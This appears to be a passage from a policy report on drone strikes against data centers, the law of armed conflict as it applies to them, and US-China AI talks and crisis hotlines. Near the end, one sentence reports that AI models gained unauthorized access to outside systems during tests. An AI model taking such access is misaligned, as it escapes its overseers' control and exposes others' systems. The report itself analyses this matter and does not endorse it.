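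Russian models already trailed the American and Chinese leaders by up to nine months, by Sberbank's own estimate. Yandex's three supercomputers ran on Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020 and are slow and expensive to replace under sanctions. When Yandex announced the machines in 2021, they had about 3,800 A100s in total, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s, or 1.5 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger. A few drones could therefore endanger much of the computing power of one of Russia's two main AI developers.

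The same number of drones would do far less to the United States or China. One percent of American data-center capacity is about 560 megawatts, or nine sites the size of Kaluga. An attacker who only wanted to delay one company's next model would have an easier task, because the largest training runs need many chips in one place.

Export controls would make it harder for China than for the United States to replace lost chips. In a war over Taiwan, neither country could count on new chips from TSMC, so a destroyed cluster would be a lasting loss for either.

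### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict sorts objects into military objectives, which an army may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. Under the standard definition, from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) emphasizes that both conditions are necessary. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must presume an object to be civilian.

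Suppose an army rents a tenth of the servers in a data center to sort its drone video, and a bank and a hospital rent the rest. The video helps soldiers find targets, so the data center contributes to military action. Just Security's lawyers consider this condition fairly easy to meet, though a contract between the army and the owner isn't enough, because the army has to use that particular data center or intend to use it.

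The second condition depends on what the attack would achieve. If the army can't sort its video without these servers, the advantage is clear. If it has copies elsewhere, the advantage is smaller but may still be definite. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), holds that backups should not affect the assessment of military advantage. Just Security's lawyers agree that a backup doesn't make the building civilian, but they would count it when deciding whether the advantage justifies the harm.

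That later step is the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so the loss of the bank's servers would not count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks it would. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* goes further and would assess the building, the servers and the data separately.

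Under either view, the attacker has to count patients who would foreseeably die because the hospital lost its records, but not the inconvenience to the bank's customers, unless losing access to their money led to something worse, such as hunger. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an object, and therefore about whether erasing the bank's records counts as damage. These rules give little weight to much of the harm that people in Dubai and Moscow experienced.

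The attacker must also take feasible precautions. If it could cut the army's access with a cyber operation, or hit only the hall with the army's servers, the ICRC's approach would require it to do so. An attacker rarely knows enough about what is inside the building to make this choice, because cloud companies do not publish which customers use which site, and software can move between sites within minutes.

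The definition makes it hard to justify attacking a rival's AI research. Just Security's lawyers argue that a data center does not become a target merely because a company once used it to train a model that soldiers now use elsewhere. A site training a new model might qualify if the armed forces were going to use the model, but delaying a rival's progress looks more like a potential advantage than a definite one. If the two countries were at peace, the attacker would first need a legal right to use force. The UN Charter allows force in self-defense against an armed attack, but a rival's training run is not an armed attack.

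### How well the justifications hold up

Iran's stated reason is the weakest, because an army must decide whether a building is a military objective before attacking it and can't lawfully attack to find out. Iran could have pointed out that Maven, an American military system that uses AI, runs on AWS. But American rules generally require cloud contractors to store government data in the United States or on military premises, which makes it less likely that the Gulf sites held any. Just Security's lawyers conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that public information doesn't settle whether they did. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes.

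Russia's claim fits the legal test better. Its Defense Ministry said the Ukrainian data centers "process and transmit intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces. *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, reported that the ministry made a similar claim about a data center in Odesa belonging to the internet company TeNet. The claim is plausible in general, because Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud. But Delta could be running on servers in another country, and the ministry gave no evidence for its statement on TeNet. The ministry also posted a picture of a drone with the captions "Digital detox" and "Mandatory!", which sounds more like a taunt to people who had lost their internet access than an account of a military operation.

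Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on its own data sites. That explains the timing but doesn't make the Russian sites lawful targets, which depends on what they do for Russia's forces. Additional Protocol I, which both countries have joined, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both sides' justifications. The pro-Russian outlet ANNA News highlighted the paper's criticism of Ukraine, which the outlet summarized as a failure to show that Russia used the sites for military purposes. That criticism would be serious even if it applied equally to Russia, because one side's violation does not excuse the other's.

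Ukraine might argue instead that Yandex and Sberbank keep the Russian economy going and so pay for the war. The US Defense Department's law of war manual accepts attacks on some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, and the United States bombed the Islamic State's oil business on that basis. Many other governments and scholars reject this reading. If the American reading applied to AI, nearly any large American or Chinese data center could become a target in a war, since the whole economy depends on them.

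### Separating soldiers from hospitals

The defender must also take feasible steps to protect its own civilians from the effects of attacks, including some before a war begins. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians later. If the defender neglects this duty, its enemy must still follow the other rules.

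The simplest step is for the armed forces to have their own data centers. South Korea built one for sensitive defense documents, and according to Just Security, a North Korean attack on it did not disrupt civilian services. Armed forces can also use portable data centers, which AWS makes for the Pentagon. If they must share data centers with civilian users, they can at least avoid those that serve hospitals or banks.

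Armed forces have reasons to resist moving their programs to separate sites. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it storage and computing power that government data centers could not provide. A separate military site is also an obvious target, whereas a program on a commercial cloud can move among dozens of buildings, though this exposes everyone else in those buildings to attack. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) connects this problem to AI, noting that American forces reportedly used AI-assisted systems to help identify and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. The more an army depends on such systems, the more an enemy gains by destroying the computers that run them, which strengthens the enemy's legal case for attacking a shared building.

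According to RUSI, governments often don't know which of their essential services depend on which data centers, so they may not realize which services are at risk. Ukraine found that storing copies of its data abroad helps, but a government that does this has to trust the host country and the company that owns the servers. Washington and Beijing trust each other's companies very little, and both prefer to keep sensitive data at home. Russia's experience shows the danger of keeping data at home without enough copies or air defenses.

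### A precedent for attacking a rival's AI

The historian OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects governments to treat data centers as legitimate strategic targets from now on, including in conflicts short of war. The Modern War Institute at West Point also expects the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets and focuses particularly on the Indo-Pacific. Data centers are large, full of fragile equipment and easy to set on fire, so even a small drone can do lasting damage. After 2026, military planners have real examples of such attacks to study.

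It is less clear that anyone has yet attacked a data center mainly to slow a rival's AI. Reuters described the October strikes as appearing to target Russia's AI ambitions, and the choice of sites partly supports this. Ukraine first hit Sasovo, which housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and later Balakovo, the planned home of an even larger one. But it also hit a site serving a social network, and in the same months it attacked refineries and online retailers' warehouses, after years of Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Companies keep AI and ordinary cloud services in the same places, so strikes on Russia's largest data centers would have hit much the same AI computers even if AI was not the target. An attack on a site used only for AI, when larger and easier targets were available, would be better evidence of intent to slow a rival's AI.

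The strikes so far therefore fit wider campaigns against infrastructure. Iran attacked the AWS sites as part of a bombardment that also hit ports and bases, and its aims appear to have been economic and psychological. All of the attackers were already at war, and none was trying to stop a rival from reaching AGI. These cases provide almost no evidence about whether a government at peace would start a war to stop an AI project, or carry out a threat of sabotage meant to deter one. The closest precedents for such attacks are strikes on the nuclear facilities of countries that had no nuclear weapons: Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

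Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from hitting Russian data centers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. This is some evidence that a nuclear power can lose valuable data centers without treating the loss as a threat to its existence. It is weak evidence about the United States and China, because Ukraine was already fighting for survival and the strikes did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Such an attack could also escalate by accident. The bank data center at Balakovo stands near the nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity, and a stray drone could have caused a nuclear emergency. Both the plant and a nearby hydroelectric station reportedly escaped damage.

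The data-center strikes probably did little to raise overall violence. In the Gulf they were a small part of a much larger bombardment. In Ukraine they added a new kind of target to a war in which each side was already attacking the other's power stations and ports. But Russia's attacks led to Ukrainian ones within weeks, so in a war between AI leaders, imitation may be a more likely danger than a rise in overall violence. Once one side had burned a data center, the other would find it harder to avoid attacking them.

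For the United States and China, the Gulf case may be more relevant than the Russian one, because Iran hit American companies without hitting American territory. American companies and their Emirati partners are building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about 80 times that of Kaluga. Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia. In a crisis, a government might consider an attack on such a site much less serious than an attack on its rival's homeland, but the rival might not. Either way, the host country would suffer the fires and outages, as the UAE and Bahrain did.

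Distance partly protects the American and Chinese mainlands from cheap drones, but in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks and used them to hit bombers at air bases. An attacker using that method against an AI campus might hope to conceal its role. The victim would then face the same problem of identifying the attacker as after a cyberattack, but a burning building on television would be much harder to ignore.

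## The record of talks and crisis channels between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to add one for AI. A government whose data centers were on fire or whose payment systems had failed would want to use such a line to ask its rival what had happened, but Beijing has left American calls unanswered at some of the tensest moments.

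### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in California. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one, with support from the science ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington saw the talks as a specialized channel for managing AI's risks, while Beijing saw them as another way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

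On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said this about their own forces. The Lima statement was a real shift for China, which two months before had declined to endorse a broader document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul.

The statement is short and not binding. It doesn't define human control, provide any way to check it, or cover AI that advises leaders. Neither government was known to be planning an automatic launch, so keeping the promise required no visible change.

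### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned session as the first under the Trump administration. Responsibility for the talks had moved to the trade negotiators. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described them as a fairly frequent and stable channel and predicted that the move would turn the talks to export controls.

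On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Washington kept chip controls out of the talks. Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) that China's Commerce Ministry described the AI session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations.

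Xi's state visit to Washington later that week turned this single session into a continuing dialogue. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet again by November and the two countries would set up a channel for incidents. It also said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same dialogue and channel but called the subject artificial intelligence. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

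Bessent set out an agenda on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A commentary from Tsinghua University noted that the Chinese government had published no clear agenda of its own, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

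After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced a further pledge in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. Under the first, humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and under the second, no major military operation should begin without a human. The second version would let a person approve an operation and then leave a swarm of drones to choose every target. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Bessent counted the pledge among the trip's main achievements, but the report of his interview mentions no results from the November dialogue.

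### Calls that went unanswered

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan island. American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials repeatedly and got no answer. About twelve hours passed before a senior Chinese diplomat met the American ambassador. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days and released them after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

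In early 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it carried spying equipment, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down on February 4, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over a line the two militaries had used since 2008. China refused, and its Defense Ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing had already suspended several other military channels in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

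The equipment worked in both cases. In 2001 Chinese officials probably had to agree on a position before any of them could speak for the government, and in 2023 they refused the call as a protest. Chinese officers have also long objected that better crisis channels would make it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China's coast. By the same reasoning, Beijing might think an AI hotline would make it safer for American companies to take risks.

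Some calls have gone through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol. Li took both calls. They may have succeeded where others failed because Milley was offering reassurance rather than asking China to explain itself.

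Neither the collision nor the balloon led to fighting, so an unanswered call need not be disastrous. But both incidents were slow, with the EP-3's crew safe on the ground and the balloon already in the sea. If malicious code were still spreading through hospitals, twelve hours of silence would be more dangerous.

### A hotline for software

Both governments know roughly what happened and whose ships were involved after a collision at sea, but the victim of a cyber intrusion and the government it suspects may both be unsure what happened and who was involved. In the months before Australia learned of the Medicare breach, a hotline to Washington would have helped only if OpenAI had told American officials about it.

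Even a government that knows the facts has trouble convincing the other side. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered an intrusion. Washington would deny it whether or not it was true, so a denial should leave Beijing's estimate at 30 percent. The table shows how other messages would change that estimate, using illustrative figures for how likely each message would be if Washington had ordered the intrusion and if it had not.

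| What Beijing receives | Likelihood if Washington ordered it | Likelihood if it did not | Chance that Washington ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Convincing computer logs | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| No convincing logs | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| A warning before Beijing notices | 2% | 30% | 3% |

An early warning is the most persuasive, because a government rarely reports its own secret operation to the victim. It could also include the intruder's network addresses, so the victim could shut the intruder out. Logs help too, but once Beijing expects to see them, an innocent government looks guiltier if it can't produce them or if its companies refuse to release them. A state planning an attack could also abuse the channel by reporting its own operation as an accident with an AI agent.

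The one well-known precedent for using such a line involves Washington and Moscow, which created a channel for cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering with the coming election. American officials saw no attack on the vote count, but they couldn't tell whether the warning was the reason.

An alert system also needs a rule about when to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If the threshold is too high, one side will learn of an accident from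 its own investigators and assume it was deliberate, while a threshold that is too low will produce so many routine reports that important ones are missed.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow exchange test messages every hour, so a missed message would show that something was wrong. If Washington and Beijing regularly reported minor AI incidents to each other, a missed report could also be a warning, and each government would gain some experience of how honest the other was.

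### Why AI resists arms control

Talks could go beyond warnings and limit what each country builds, as Cold War missile treaties did. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House, think AI is poorly suited to such a treaty. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving away other secrets. This was possible for missile silos, which have no civilian use.

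Military AI looks much like civilian AI. The same chips can train a customer-service program one month and a targeting program the next, with no visible change to the building. To tell them apart, treaty inspectors would have to examine the code, the training data and the finished model, which include some of a company's or army's most valuable secrets. AI is also used so widely across an economy and its armed forces that inspectors would see a great deal unrelated to the treaty. Governments would therefore accept only inspections that were too weak to work.

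Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel instead, in which the leading states and companies set common standards for AI. Few companies can make the best chips or train the best models, so those that can might deny their products to anyone who broke the rules. Nuclear exporters did something similar after India tested a bomb in 1974. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for their sales.

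A cartel works best when its members mainly want to restrain outsiders. The seven nuclear exporters did not have to trust one another about their arsenals, but the two leading members of an AI cartel would worry mainly about each other. If a standard required safety tests before training a larger model, each would want proof that the other had run them, and inspectors would still need intrusive access. Open-weight models are also a problem because a cartel can't withdraw them after release.

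China would have its own reasons to refuse. American chip controls already depend on a group of suppliers that excludes China, and if a cartel set standards while those controls continued, Beijing would see it as the same policy under a new name. Companies that agreed to hold products back could also break antitrust laws, or use safety rules to keep out smaller competitors.

Other researchers dispute that inspections must be intrusive. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes building software into each AI chip that would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep training records, which inspectors could use to check that a permitted training run had produced the snapshot, without learning everything about the model. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

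Such a system could limit very large training runs, but it wouldn't show how an army used a finished model. The proposal therefore weakens Vaynman and Volpe's argument about training more than their argument about use. China would also have to accept monitoring software on its chips, and it already suspected tampering with the H200s that Nvidia wanted to sell it.

### Whether restraint would cost the lead

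In September, when reporters asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that some safety measures were needed but called losing the American lead a national security threat. Bessent says the lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and points to their use in cyberattacks. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, urged Trump to avoid strategic concessions at the Washington summit.

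The best evidence for this position is how close China is. If the United States leads by four to nine months, a three-month pause that China ignored would leave it one to six months ahead, and a year-long pause would put it behind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes roughly this view, and has called for slower development but only to the extent that American companies keep their lead. This calculation holds only if Chinese laboratories keep their current pace. To the extent that they learn from the outputs of American models, an American pause would slow them too.

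Other officials think safety cooperation doesn't require anyone to slow down. Bessent himself said that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Former officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, added that talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese negotiators can read the same argument, which could make them less candid. American advice to Moscow on nuclear locks is a precedent for helping a rival avoid accidents. But some safety knowledge is hard to share safely, because a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid would help a rival build a model that can. Sharing incident reports and procedures for human approval carries less of this risk.

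Chinese commentators mostly blame the American view of AI as a race. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that worry about China was pushing safety aside in Washington and would make common rules harder to write. He also said that governance should not be used to lock in one country's advantage. The Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. These critics rely largely on statements by American leaders, and Trump and Johnson did cite the race as a reason to limit regulation. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

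This account leaves out China's part in the contest. Beijing has subsidized its chipmakers for years and turned away American chips to protect them. Its calls for cooperation are hard to judge because it has no public agenda. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators go further and say Washington sought the talks because it feared losing. Accidents are a simpler explanation for the alert system. Eleven days before Bessent proposed it, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests.

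### What the talks have changed

Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in Busan almost a year before the AI dialogue first met, so the dialogue can't have caused it. Mutual economic damage explains the truce better. The two governments then added AI to an existing trade negotiation, with the same officials in charge.

There is little sign that the talks have changed either side's behavior. Washington made its distillation accusations twelve days before the Manhattan session and restricted chip rentals three days before the Shenzhen summit. American officials suspect hackers linked to China of breaching federal systems that month. Trump accepted the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add other guardrails. As far as is publicly known, nothing the two governments agreed has led a laboratory to delay a model or either army to withdraw a weapon.

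The talks may have prevented something worse. Beijing protested against the November chip rule but did not cancel the summit, and regular meetings may have made both sides less eager to retaliate. But the approaching end of the truce also gave them reason to be careful, so the two effects can't be separated yet.

An earlier agreement shows that even when behavior changes, it is hard to tell whether diplomacy was the cause. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye found that intrusions by China-based groups had dropped sharply by 2016, but the drop had begun in 2014, before the promise. Other possible causes include Xi's reorganization of the armed forces during those years, US hacking charges against five Chinese military officers, and US threats of sanctions. In late 2018,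 a senior NSA official said China had broken the agreement.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, about four weeks before the trade truce expires. AsiaOne expects them to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the truce.
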